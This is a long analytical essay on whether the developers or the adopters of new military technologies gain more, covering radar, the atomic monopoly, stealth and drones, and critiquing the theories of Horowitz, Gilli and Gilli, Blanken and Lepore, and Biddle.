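Germany had a good claim to be the developer of radar. Heinrich Hertz discovered in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a device for detecting ships on the Rhine, but few people wanted it. In the 1930s Germany and Britain each developed radar in secret. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis written at the US Air Force's Air University, compares the two programmes. The German sets were technically better. Germany's Freya radar, ready by 1938, used shorter wavelengths and was more accurate than Chain Home, the line of stations that Britain began developing in 1935.

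Germany also had more resources. In 1940 it had about 17 percent of the world total on one index of national power, and Britain had about 9 percent. The index averages a country's share of the world's people, troops, military spending, energy use and steel production.

Britain differed in having one specific problem to solve. German aircraft had bombed London in the First World War, and the British wanted warning if bombers came again. Hitler's planners focused on short offensives and put less effort into defensive radar. Brow argues that Britain's clear purpose gave its scientists and air force officers a reason to work closely together.

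Britain built what became known as the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Coastal radar stations telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff compared the reports and removed duplicates. Observers on the ground tracked aircraft after they crossed the coast. Controllers directed fighters towards the raid by radio, so pilots could wait on the ground instead of wasting fuel and energy on constant patrols. German units also received radar warnings, but Germany had no central system for acting on them.

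The Germans came close to discovering Britain's radar network in the summer of 1939, when they sent an airship along the British coast to listen for radar. Its receivers covered the short wavelengths that German sets used and also detected Chain Home's 12-metre signals. But General Wolfgang Martini, the head of Luftwaffe signals, could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. When the Luftwaffe's chief of intelligence surveyed British air strength in July 1940, he did not mention the radar network.

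Brow puts Britain's lead at about nine months in 1940, which is generous if he means only the Battle of Britain, usually dated by British historians from July to October. The lead ended once Allied bombing gave Germany a reason to build its own integrated air defence. Because both countries had working radar at nearly the same time, the whole lead came from Britain absorbing the technology faster. Britain did gain as a developer, but its gain came from a system of telephones, plotting tables and trained controllers that Germany could have built.

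### The American atomic monopoly

The United States exploded its first atomic bombs in July and August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the American monopoly to last at least twenty years. In 1948 he was still writing that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skilled people to build a bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos, where the American bomb was designed, were much more accurate. They stated in September 1945 that other countries could probably build one within a few years, because the underlying science was already public.

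Stalin ordered his scientists to work quickly and ignore the cost. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed them details of the American atomic bomb design, which saved them time, though Brow thinks they would have succeeded without this help.

In Brow's account, the four-year nuclear monopoly let the United States offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe while sending its own soldiers home and returning factories to civilian work. He also follows Horowitz in arguing that the monopoly gave President Truman the confidence to keep American forces committed to Europe, and he thinks it helped the United States resist Soviet pressure on Berlin in 1948.

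The bomb did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe, prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin a few months later. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. Some American officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb, but the government rejected the idea. The American arsenal was small for much of this period, with about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and around 50 a year later. The bomb clearly did not allow the United States to dictate terms, but its value as a deterrent is uncertain because we cannot know what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had it.

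Brow dates the end of the American advantage to 1949, arguing that even a few Soviet bombs made nuclear war too dangerous to be useful. That seems too early. By his own figures, the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads in 1960 and the Soviet Union had 354. For much of the 1950s, the Soviet Union also had few ways to deliver a bomb to an American city.

The hydrogen bomb raises a similar dating problem. The United States tested a two-stage bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test one until November 1955, a lag of three years. Brow puts the lag at nine months by counting to the Soviet test of August 1953, but that device was a different and much weaker design.

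### Stealth and precision weapons in 1991

Stealth aircraft reflect very little radar energy back to the enemy. Most designers in the early 1970s thought this was not worth pursuing, because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section (how large it looks to radar):

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the detection range by only about 16 percent. Halving the range requires a cross-section 16 times smaller, and cutting the range by 90 percent requires one 10,000 times smaller.

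In the mid-1970s, engineers at the American company Lockheed found a way to make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. They built it out of flat, angled panels and used a computer to calculate how it would reflect radar. Part of the theory came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, whose work American intelligence had translated in 1971. Soviet leaders had the science but chose to spend their money on air defence. The United States then refused to admit that its programme existed. Alan Brown, one of the Lockheed engineers, explained that this secrecy also hid that such an aircraft was possible, since other countries would not spend much on something they thought impossible.

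In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 stealth aircraft flew about 2 percent of attack sorties and struck nearly 40 percent of strategic targets, such as command centres. It could do this because it combined stealth with laser-guided bombs, which American forces had already used in Vietnam. This combination let the United States attack central Baghdad on the first night without first destroying the air defences around it. Even so, less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles aircraft used in the war were guided.

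The United States developed stealth aircraft and clearly gained from using them against Iraq, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent. In 1990 the United States had more than ten times Iraq's share on the index that favoured Germany over Britain in 1940. It also had allies, nearby bases and months to prepare. The coalition would almost certainly have won without stealth aircraft, though it might have lost more planes.

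Stealth may also have helped before anyone used it in war. Stealth aircraft never fought the Soviet air defences they were built to defeat, but in 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, said that America's ability to get through those defences had forced the Soviet Union to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on strengthening them. That figure reflects the threat from all American bombers. Brow links Western investment in technologies like stealth directly to the Soviet collapse, but he names a weak economy as the main cause.

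### Why some leads lasted longer

Brow compares leads of about nine months for radar, four years for the atomic bomb and nearly twenty years for stealth. He considers four possible reasons: how well the country fitted the technology into a wider system and strategy, the political situation, scientific and industrial resources, and secrecy. He ranks the first two highest, in that order. He argues that a country needs resources to compete at all, and that secrecy usually adds only a little time to a lead.

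The political explanation is convincing for stealth. The Soviet Union was the only rival likely to answer it soon, and it collapsed in 1991. For the next decade the United States fought countries such as Iraq and Serbia that could not build anything similar. Serbian forces did shoot down an F-117 in March 1999, after American aircraft had flown the same routes for several days, but one loss did not end the advantage. When the United States first had the atomic bomb, by contrast, the Soviet Union was intact and willing to spend almost anything to build its own.

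His ranking of the causes is less convincing, because three cases are too few to separate the effects of four causes, especially when several of them change together. By his own account, fitting the weapon into a wider system mattered little in the atomic case. Secrecy may also have mattered more than he suggests, since it protected stealth for more than a decade before the aircraft's first real test.

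Brow also measures the three leads differently. He ends the radar lead when the rival has built an equivalent system, and the atomic lead at the rival's first test. He counts the stealth lead from the mid-1980s to 2002, when a Washington think tank published its first papers on how other countries might keep American forces at a distance, although no rival had a stealth fighter in service by then. Waiting for one would have made the lead well over thirty years, and counting only from the Gulf War to 2002 would have made it eleven.

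### Why six cases cannot give a frequency

The lag in the table is the time between the developer having the weapon and the chief beneficiary having it. Where the developer is also the chief beneficiary, the lag is the time until the main rival had an equivalent or, for stealth, a counter.

| Case | Developer | Chief beneficiary | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | China | European states | 300 to 400 years | Britain defeated China in 1842 |
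| Railway, rifle and telegraph | Several countries; Prussia for the needle gun | Prussia | Little or none for the railway and telegraph | Prussia defeated Austria, then led the German states to victory over France |
| Armed drones | Israel and the United States | Azerbaijan, in a war between regular armies | About 15 years, from the first Predator strike to Azerbaijan's first use of an attack drone in 2016 | Azerbaijan retook territory in 44 days |
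| Early-warning radar | Germany and Britain, separately | Britain | Close to zero for the sets; about nine months for a working system | Britain kept Germany from winning control of its skies |
| Atomic bomb | United States | United States | 4 years | Some deterrence and leverage, but no Soviet withdrawal |
| Stealth and precision weapons | United States | United States | Nearly 20 years, on Brow's dating | A US-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq |

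These cases show that developers sometimes gain most, but not always. They can't be used to estimate how often, because I chose three cases in which developers gained most and three in which adopters did.

A list that grew up naturally would not be much better, because people remember surprises. Suppose that developers gained most from 80 technologies out of 100 and others gained most from 20. If historians write about 10 percent of the first group, because there is little to explain, and 60 percent of the second, they will describe 8 cases in which the developer won and 12 in which someone else did. A reader would conclude that developers usually lose, when they actually won four times out of five. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. Naval Gazing (2025), a blog on naval history, describes a similar bias in how people choose which armed forces to accuse of "fighting the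 last war". It points out that a navy that had fully accepted the most ambitious claims for air power in 1920 would have been in trouble if war had come in 1925, but nobody tells that story because no such war happened.

Other biases may work in the developers' favour. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that American stories about how technology won past wars encourage too much faith in new weapons. Scholars also study almost only the reforms that made armed forces more effective, according to a 2006 review of the field by Adam Grissom, which Kuo quotes. In an influential 1991 book, Stephen Rosen left out clearly mistaken innovations because he could not find a clear American example. Leaving out failures probably improves developers' record more than adopters', since developers have to try ideas before anyone knows whether they work. *All the Ships that Never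 Sank*, a 2020 political science conference paper, concludes in its abstract that "severe selection bias" undermines the whole literature. We don't know which group the biases favour overall.

Many technologies also have more than one inventor, so the count changes easily with the definition of "developer." If the developer is whoever built the earliest working device, radar counts as German because of Hülsmeyer, and others gained most in four of the six cases. If a country counts as a developer whenever it independently created an important part of the technology, Prussia qualifies because of the needle gun, and developers gained most in four of the six.

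Comparing one developer with every possible adopter creates another problem, which I think people often overlook. Suppose 20 countries adopt a weapon and each has only a 5 percent chance of using it better than its developer did. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will do better is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

For most weapons, at least one adopter may have made better use of them than the developer, even if the typical adopter did far worse. We remember Germany's tanks and Azerbaijan's drones, but Iraq was an adopter too. In 1991 it had one of the world's largest armies, but its imported tanks, aircraft and air defences helped it little in the Gulf War.

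Unused inventions are missing from the record. We know about Hülsmeyer's device because radar later became important. Otherwise it would probably be a forgotten patent, and nobody would count it as a case in which the developer gained nothing.

Horowitz and Pindyck's review is the broadest survey of what scholars have studied. According to ahmedoglu's summary, it covers 60 cases of military innovation from 79 books and articles. Some cases, such as nuclear warfare and counterinsurgency, appear often, while others hardly appear. Horowitz and Pindyck drew on works cited in two earlier reviews of the field, so their list reflects which cases interested scholars and was not meant to be a sample of all military technologies.

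The list also mixes different kinds of change. As Inkstick Media notes, one of the cases is the mass conscription of revolutionary France, which involved no new machine to develop. Horowitz and Pindyck define the first mover as the state that first took an innovation from invention to implementation, so counting how many of the 60 first movers did well would not show whether developers or adopters gain more.

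### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a list of weapons compiled without looking at what happened later. It could include every new type of weapon that the major powers formally tested between, say, 1850 and 2000, even the ones they rejected. Trial and procurement records would be a reasonable source, although secret programmes would leave gaps.

Researchers would have to decide what makes a country a developer before they looked at results. They would record the dates of invention, fielding and effective use separately for each country. They would also need to follow every country that had access to the weapon, including those that bought it and achieved nothing with it, and compare the developer with both the average adopter and the most successful one.

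Measuring the gains would be the hardest part, because many weapons are never used against the enemy they were built for. The researchers would probably have to record some results as unknown rather than count peace as a success for whoever had the weapon.

Comparisons in which the technology stays nearly the same could be more informative. At Savo Island in August 1942, Allied warships had radar and a larger force than the Japanese, who had no radar, but they lost four heavy cruisers and sank nothing. At Cape Saint George in November 1943, American destroyers with radar sank three Japanese destroyers without being hit. The US Navy had spent the months between the battles learning to fight at night. Its radar sets had also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that learning.

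## What decides whether a latecomer can match or surpass the developer?

To match a developer, a latecomer has to obtain an equivalent weapon and then train its forces to use it well. Scholars disagree about which step stops most latecomers, so they also disagree about how long a developer can expect to stay ahead. "Developer" here means a country, except where Horowitz applies his theory to terrorist groups.

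### The advantage of coming second

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialise late have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can borrow machines and methods that others spent decades inventing. Many theories of international relations assume the same is true of weapons, an assumption Gilli and Gilli (2019) dispute in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. As they describe it, the reasoning is that an imitator saves much of the cost of research, avoids the developer's dead ends, and can spend the savings on improving the weapon.

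The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states to copy a rival's better weapons quickly, because no higher authority protects states from one another and a state that ignores those weapons risks defeat. He concluded that the weapons of the major powers come to "look much the same all over the world".

Japan's navy is a good example of a latecomer catching up with the developer. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made. It bought foreign ships, tested them thoroughly and improved on them, and by 1913 it had two capital ships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. By the 1920s Japanese dockyards could build warships as good as anyone's.

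But Waltz's argument mainly explains why states want to copy weapons, not whether they can. Gilli and Gilli also point out that if copying were always cheap and quick, it would be hard to explain why any state pays to invent weapons instead of waiting to copy them.

### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) presents adoption capacity theory, a two-part account of what a country needs in order to adopt a military innovation.

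Financial intensity is how much money a country needs to adopt the innovation. It depends on the price of each ship, aircraft or bomb, and it is lower when civilian industry already makes the underlying technology, because commercial customers have paid part of the cost.

Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz can't observe this directly, so he estimates it from how much a force spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its main task and how old it is. He expects older forces to find change harder because they have had longer to build up rules and groups that would lose from change.

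The two demands together determine how fast an innovation spreads and who gains from it.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Expected spread | Expected effect on the first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Short advantage |
| High | Low | Mostly to rich states | Advantage lasts until other rich states pay for it |
| Low | High | To newer or more flexible forces | Advantage lasts only until a flexible rival adopts; established powers may fall behind |
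| High | High | Slow, to very few | Longest advantage |

Horowitz defines the first mover as whoever first puts an innovation into practice, so Britain could develop the carrier and still miss the long advantage that his theory predicts for carrier warfare.

Horowitz's theory differs most from Waltz's on innovations that cost little but require a force to change its methods. A rich state can buy an expensive weapon, but it cannot use money to persuade officers to abandon the methods that earned them their promotions. A leading force also has more to lose from change, because its lead depends on its present methods. Horowitz therefore expects the strongest forces to adopt such innovations slowly, even when they can easily afford them.

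### Horowitz's evidence

Horowitz tested the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleships and suicide bombing. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's book for Air University Press, summarises the results.

Carrier warfare requires a great deal of money and reorganisation, and few navies have adopted it. Most countries worried about carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them.

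Nuclear weapons are expensive, but they require less reorganisation. They spread first to major powers, and many other states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Horowitz argues that the cost has fallen over time as information has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience. A state can also build a nuclear programme gradually, and even a crude bomb gives it enormous power. North Korea, which first tested one in 2006, has gained this power without coming close to matching the American arsenal.

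A developer can damage its own position if its new weapon makes obsolete the weapons in which it already leads. In Horowitz's battleship case, Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* was so much better than earlier battleships that it reduced the value of every older fleet, including Britain's own, which was the largest. After a period of inferiority, Germany gained from this because it had fewer old ships to replace.

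Suicide bombing, which spread from the early 1980s, is cheap but hard for many organisations to adopt. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, and it loses their experience when they die. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA had succeeded with other methods and never adopted suicide bombing, whereas al-Qaeda did. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* covers both groups that adopted the tactic and groups that did not, which avoids one of the biases in the historical record of weapons. He found that links between groups also helped the tactic spread.

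This is the book's most ambitious statistical test, and it has attracted the most criticism. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the data and found that it no longer supported the theory. Horowitz replied, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) answered him in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

The data cover 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz used a group's age to measure how rigid it was, but he calculated age by subtracting the group's founding year from 2006, so the variable records when a group began rather than how long it lasted. A group that existed only in 1983 has an age of 23, and one that existed only in 2005 has an age of 1.

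Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted it because they were young and flexible, or because the tactic was already famous when they formed. The age variable cannot separate these explanations.

Horowitz replied that he needed to use the founding date because his theory predicts that groups founded before 1981 would find the new tactic harder to adopt. He also tried a different measure of age and removed groups that had disappeared before 1987, when few groups had seen the tactic in use. Gilli and Gilli thought these changes helped with the second problem but left the effect of 2001 unresolved.

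They also objected that a group might not adopt suicide bombing simply because it didn't need to. So they added a measure of how many armoured vehicles the group's enemy had per hundred soldiers, on the theory that groups turn to suicide bombing when other attacks on a well-protected enemy fail. With this measure included, the link between age and adoption was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks.

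Both measures are crude, and a non-significant result does not show that organisation has no effect. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that organisation matters for other innovations, including drones. The test leaves adoption capacity theory plausible but adds little support, so the theory rests mainly on the historical cases. One weakness of those cases is that researchers can easily decide an innovation required great organisational change after seeing which forces failed to adopt it. A stronger test would rate each innovation before looking at who adopted it.

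### Are modern weapons too complicated to copy?

Horowitz wrote in his 2010 book that copying specific technologies is not difficult. Gilli and Gilli agree that this was true a century ago but argue that the most advanced weapons have become too complex to copy easily.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software code, compared with 1.7 million for the F-22 stealth fighter. More components mean more ways for them to interfere with one another. The number of possible pairs among n components is:

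n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A system with 300 components has 44,850 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so these counts exaggerate the problem, but they show why the work of making the parts fit together grows much faster than the number of parts.

Gilli and Gilli say that complexity has removed both conditions that once made weapons easy to copy. The first was that copying required little of what they call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, test sites and skilled people a country needs to understand and reproduce a foreign weapon. (Absorption time is different and concerns using a weapon well.) In the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines with the tools they had. The Soviet Union later learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but it lacked milling machines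 accurate enough to make them.

The second condition was that knowledge spread easily. Much of what engineers know about a modern weapon is tacit: they learned it through experience and cannot fully write it down. In the 2000s the United States struggled to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and most of the experts had left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

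Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22. They chose these cases because, under the usual theory, China should have done better. China's economy and military budget grew far faster than Germany's had, and China had much more access to foreign technology.

Germany made a poor start. Its navy had known about the idea of a battleship armed mainly with big guns since 1903, but its yards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the building programme, feared that bigger ships would cost too much for his supporters in parliament. He had also discouraged research on turbines, the engines that made *Dreadnought* faster than piston-engined ships.

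Germany still caught up in three to five years. By 1911 German companies, including those with no foreign partner, could build modern turbines. The German navy tested a British rangefinder against its own and found the two performed about equally. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

But catching up technically did not give Germany control of the sea. Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland and Germany had 16. Germany sank more ships than it lost, but its fleet returned to port and the British blockade continued.

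China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained wreckage from the F-117 that Serbian forces had shot down. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli argue that it was still inferior. The small wings near its nose made it easier for radar to see, and it lacked engines that could sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and an advanced engine exploded in a ground test in 2015.

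Copying did not save China much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. Building more F-22s would have been expensive even for the United States, which stopped production in 2011. A 2017 study put the cost of restarting at about $10 billion, though some of that would have gone to suppliers and production lines rather than to recovering lost knowledge.

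The comparison is persuasive about stealth fighters but less so about complexity in general, because some of the difference in speed must come from the two countries' starting points. Germany had little experience of building battleships, but it already had excellent steel, chemical and electrical industries. It was also ahead in armour, since six inches from the German firm Krupp was about as good as eight inches of the British-made armour of the time. China in the 1990s was a much poorer country, and its experience with combat aircraft was mostly of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

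Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has also fitted the J-20 with better Chinese engines, built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and flown a second stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. This does not prove that the J-20 equals the F-22, but a larger number of slightly worse aircraft may be enough for China's purposes. The evidence now suggests that complexity only delayed China, by a decade or two.

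### Objections to the complexity argument

Gilli and Gilli's argument impressed the political scientist Robert Farley. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019), he noted that most scholars thought the advantage of being first was shrinking, whereas Gilli and Gilli's work suggested it might be growing. In another piece for The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, he then criticised their article.

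Farley's main objection is that *Dreadnought* and the F-22 are different kinds of innovation. *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. The United States and Japan both had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built their ships more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing technologies, are a better modern equivalent of *Dreadnought*, and he says China has mastered them more successfully than stealth.

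In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli accept that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others, but say the growth in complexity over 150 years matters more. Warship building was the aerospace industry of its day, and *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its time.

That answer compares the two weapons but does not address simpler modern ones. Farley points out that many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles if they choose to. If such a missile can sink a ship that only a few countries can build, the ship's complexity does not protect its developer. Mauro Gilli replied to a similar point in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019). He said China had also spent heavily on carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests it does not think missiles are enough.

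Farley also says that Gilli and Gilli neglect the arms trade and export controls. A country that can buy a weapon, or the machines to make it, does not have to work everything out itself. A British yard built Japan's battlecruiser *Kongō*, and Japanese yards then built three more of the same class. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union solved its propeller problem by illegally buying accurate milling machines from a Japanese company. These cases suggest that developers partly control how quickly others catch up, because they and their allies decide what to sell.

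Gilli and Gilli's predictions fared worst on drones. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that simple countermeasures limited the usefulness of current drones and that most countries lacked the communications to use them. He thought the debate about drone warfare had almost disappeared. The following year, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia with the help of imported drones. Good drones may still be hard to develop, as the two researchers argued, but Azerbaijan benefited from them without having to develop them.

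In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) counted how often later patents cited those filed by organisations that do military work. After controlling for other influences, he found no difference in how fast military and civilian technologies spread, although most experts had expected military technology to spread more slowly. The result is weaker evidence about rivals copying weapons, because patents describe only what can be written down and governments keep many of their most important inventions secret.

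Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article, and the journal printed their responses with a reply from Gilli and Gilli as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Horowitz and the Gillis have long disagreed about the main obstacle to imitation. Horowitz argues that it is usually money and organisation, while the Gillis argue that it is now the difficulty of making the weapon at all. Both can be right about the same weapon. A stealth fighter's complexity makes it expensive to develop, which raises what Horowitz calls financial intensity, but building one also takes tacit knowledge that money alone cannot quickly buy.

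Gilli and Gilli assumed in 2019 that AI could assist experienced designers but not replace their intuition. AI has improved so much since then that this assumption needs retesting. If AI systems can do more of the design and testing themselves, a country with few experienced engineers may catch up faster.

### When should the leader hold a weapon back?

The developer can also choose when to reveal a new weapon, or whether to build it at all. Leo Blanken, a defence analyst, and Jason Lepore, an economist, have modelled this choice. They summarise their reasoning with Stephen Rodriguez in *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, 2017). Fielding a better weapon gives the leader an immediate gain but also shows rivals what is possible, so they get an equivalent sooner. The leader should therefore push ahead when competition is intense and hold back when it has no serious rival.

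A simple calculation shows the trade-off. This is a much-reduced version for illustration and not Blanken and Lepore's own model. The leader should field the weapon now if:

a × L > b × R

Here a is the yearly value of being the only country with the new weapon, and L is the number of years before a rival copies it. b is the yearly value of the leader's existing superiority, and R is the number of years before a rival would produce the new weapon anyway.

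Suppose that a is 10, L is 4 years and b is 3. Fielding the weapon is then worth 40 (10 × 4). Waiting is worth 60 (3 × 20) if nobody else would produce the weapon for 20 years, but only 15 (3 × 5) if a rival would have it in five. The leader should therefore wait only if it expects more than about 13 years before anyone else produces the weapon. If war is likely, the next few years matter more, which strengthens the case for fielding it.

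Britain followed both policies. For much of the nineteenth century it studied submarines, mines and torpedoes but did little to develop them, because they were cheap weapons that other countries could use against its large surface fleet. In 1901 Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of the navy's ship design and building, described how the navy had tested a submarine design from about 1879, found it practical and given the inventor no further encouragement. He thought that treating later designs the same way had delayed the submarine by about 20 years.

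By then Germany had begun to build a large fleet, and the navy's political leadership decided that it could no longer discourage submarine development. Britain had more submarines than Germany when war broke out in 1914, so it had not lost much by waiting. But Wilson's estimate of 20 years is hard to accept, since inventors in France and the United States had carried on without British help. Britain's first submarine, launched in 1901, was an American design built under licence. The delay also did not keep Britain safe, as German submarines came close to cutting off its supplies in 1917.

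Admiral John Fisher, who headed the Royal Navy from 1904, chose the opposite policy with *Dreadnought*. Blanken and Lepore's reasoning supports him. The naval race with Germany was becoming serious, and American and Japanese designers already had the same idea, so R was small. If Fisher had waited, someone else would soon have made Britain's older battleships obsolete.

However, Britain could build ships faster than anyone. It completed *Dreadnought* in a little over a year, while the first American and Japanese ships of this kind took several years. Fisher could have prepared a design and waited for another navy to start, much as Britain had overtaken France with steam warships. Horowitz's finding that the new ships helped Germany makes this option look better. But waiting would have depended on Britain noticing foreign progress in time, and a rival may hide its work better than the leader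 expects. Fisher's choice to go first was probably reasonable given what he knew.

Blanken and his co-authors think the United States was wrong to develop the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters in the 1990s, when no country could challenge it in the air. They say China then quickly came close to matching them with its J-31, which was probably based on stolen designs. This contradicts Gilli and Gilli, who say that theft helped China only a little. Later events support Gilli and Gilli on how quickly China caught up. The J-31 was still a prototype in 2017, and the J-35, which was developed from it, entered service around 2025, about twenty years after the F-22.

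Gilli and Gilli's work also suggests that a long delay is risky. If a country can develop a weapon only with teams that have built similar ones, it cannot stop for twenty years and start again when a rival appears. The United States had this problem on a small scale with Fogbank. A leader that wants to hold a weapon back may have to keep building prototypes.

### How much is better technology worth in battle?

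These theories all assume that better weapons matter a good deal. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, doubts that they usually do in land warfare. He argues that how an army fights has more effect than its equipment or numbers.

One of the views he rejects is dyadic technology theory, which holds that the side with better weapons than its opponent should win. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) links this view to Lanchester's equations, which military analysts have used for about a century to model battles. In the best-known version:

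fighting strength = weapon effectiveness × (number of fighters)²

Under Lanchester's square law, an army with half as many soldiers as its enemy needs weapons four times as effective to be equally strong. The law doesn't account for whether soldiers take cover or walk across open ground.

Biddle compared how modern the two sides' weapons were in land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that their technology was, on average, less than three years apart. Yet some armies won easily and others lost badly. The average gap in technology is probably too small to explain such large differences in results.

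He explains the results by what he calls the modern system, a set of methods that armies developed in the First World War to survive heavy firepower. Soldiers spread out and use cover, while artillery and other weapons force the enemy to take cover so that small units can advance. Defenders spread their positions over a wide area and keep reserves to counterattack. Many armies know these methods but cannot use them well, because the methods require long training and junior leaders who can make their own decisions. A ruler who fears a coup may not want such independent officers.

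Biddle tests the argument on battles in which technology or numbers should have led to a different result. In March 1918 machine guns and artillery favoured the defender, as they had for three years, but German troops using the new methods broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with three armoured divisions and control of the air. But the Germans were defending in depth, and the British advanced only a few miles and lost hundreds of tanks.

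In the 1991 Gulf War, American technology was much better than Iraq's, but Biddle notes that US Marines in older tanks also suffered few losses. He thinks advanced weapons allowed skilled troops to punish Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, far more severely than older weapons could have. Against an enemy that made fewer mistakes, the same weapons would have achieved less.

If he is right, technology widens the gap between armies that fight well and armies that fight badly, but makes less difference between two armies that both fight well. A developer would gain a lot from a new weapon against a weak army and much less against its most capable rival. That fits Britain's experience in North Africa, where tanks as good as the enemy's did not make up for poor cooperation between tanks, infantry and artillery.

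The three-year average is weaker evidence than it appears. It hides unusual wars such as the 1991 Gulf War, and two weapons of the same age can differ greatly in quality. It also leaves out governments that gave in to a far better-armed enemy without fighting, so the largest gaps may be missing from the data. Most importantly, most of the opponents had similar technology, so their wars cannot show what a very large gap would do. Biddle's figures are a good reason to doubt that a lead of two or three years wins land wars, but they are less informative about a lead of twenty years.

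They also do not apply directly to the sea and air, where people fight through machines and have fewer places to hide. Even on land, skill may partly reflect economic development. Economically developed countries consistently outfought less developed ones in battles and wars between 1898 and 1987. Rich countries can pay for better equipment and tend to have better-educated soldiers, so it is hard to separate the effects of wealth, technology and method.

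### When each theory favours the developer

These theories conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parts of the timing formula. Gilli and Gilli explain the diffusion lag for complex weapons. Horowitz's organisational capital affects how quickly each side absorbs an innovation, and his financial intensity affects whether a rival can adopt it at all. Blanken and Lepore address when the developer should introduce the innovation, and Biddle addresses how much each year of the lead is worth once fighting starts.

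| Theory | Developer gains most when | Latecomer gains most when |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of backwardness, and Waltz | War comes before rivals have finished copying | Rivals feel threatened and have time to borrow the technology |
| Adoption capacity | The innovation is expensive and the developer has already reorganised to use it | The innovation is cheap but disruptive, and the developer is attached to older methods |
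| Complexity | The weapon has many closely connected parts and depends on experienced teams | The weapon is simple, combines existing technologies or is for sale |
| Blanken and Lepore | It fields the weapon when competition is intense or rivals are close to having it | The developer reveals a weapon long before it needs one |
| Biddle | Its own forces fight well and the enemy's do not | The latecomer has the more skilful forces |

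The evidence best supports a narrow version of each theory. Industrial powers could copy one another's weapons quickly before 1914, but the complexity of stealth fighters has since made them slower to copy. Organisation clearly affected who used tanks and aircraft carriers well, though nobody can reliably measure it in advance.

The theories still lead to different conclusions about the F-22. Gilli and Gilli would count the long delay before China had anything similar as a success for the developer. Blanken and his co-authors would say that the United States paid for much of that lead when it had no rival to use it against. Biddle's argument, if it applies to air combat at all, implies that the result of a war would depend heavily on each side's pilots and commanders, but the F-22 and the J-20 have never fought each other.

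## Does AI spread like a weapon or like electricity?

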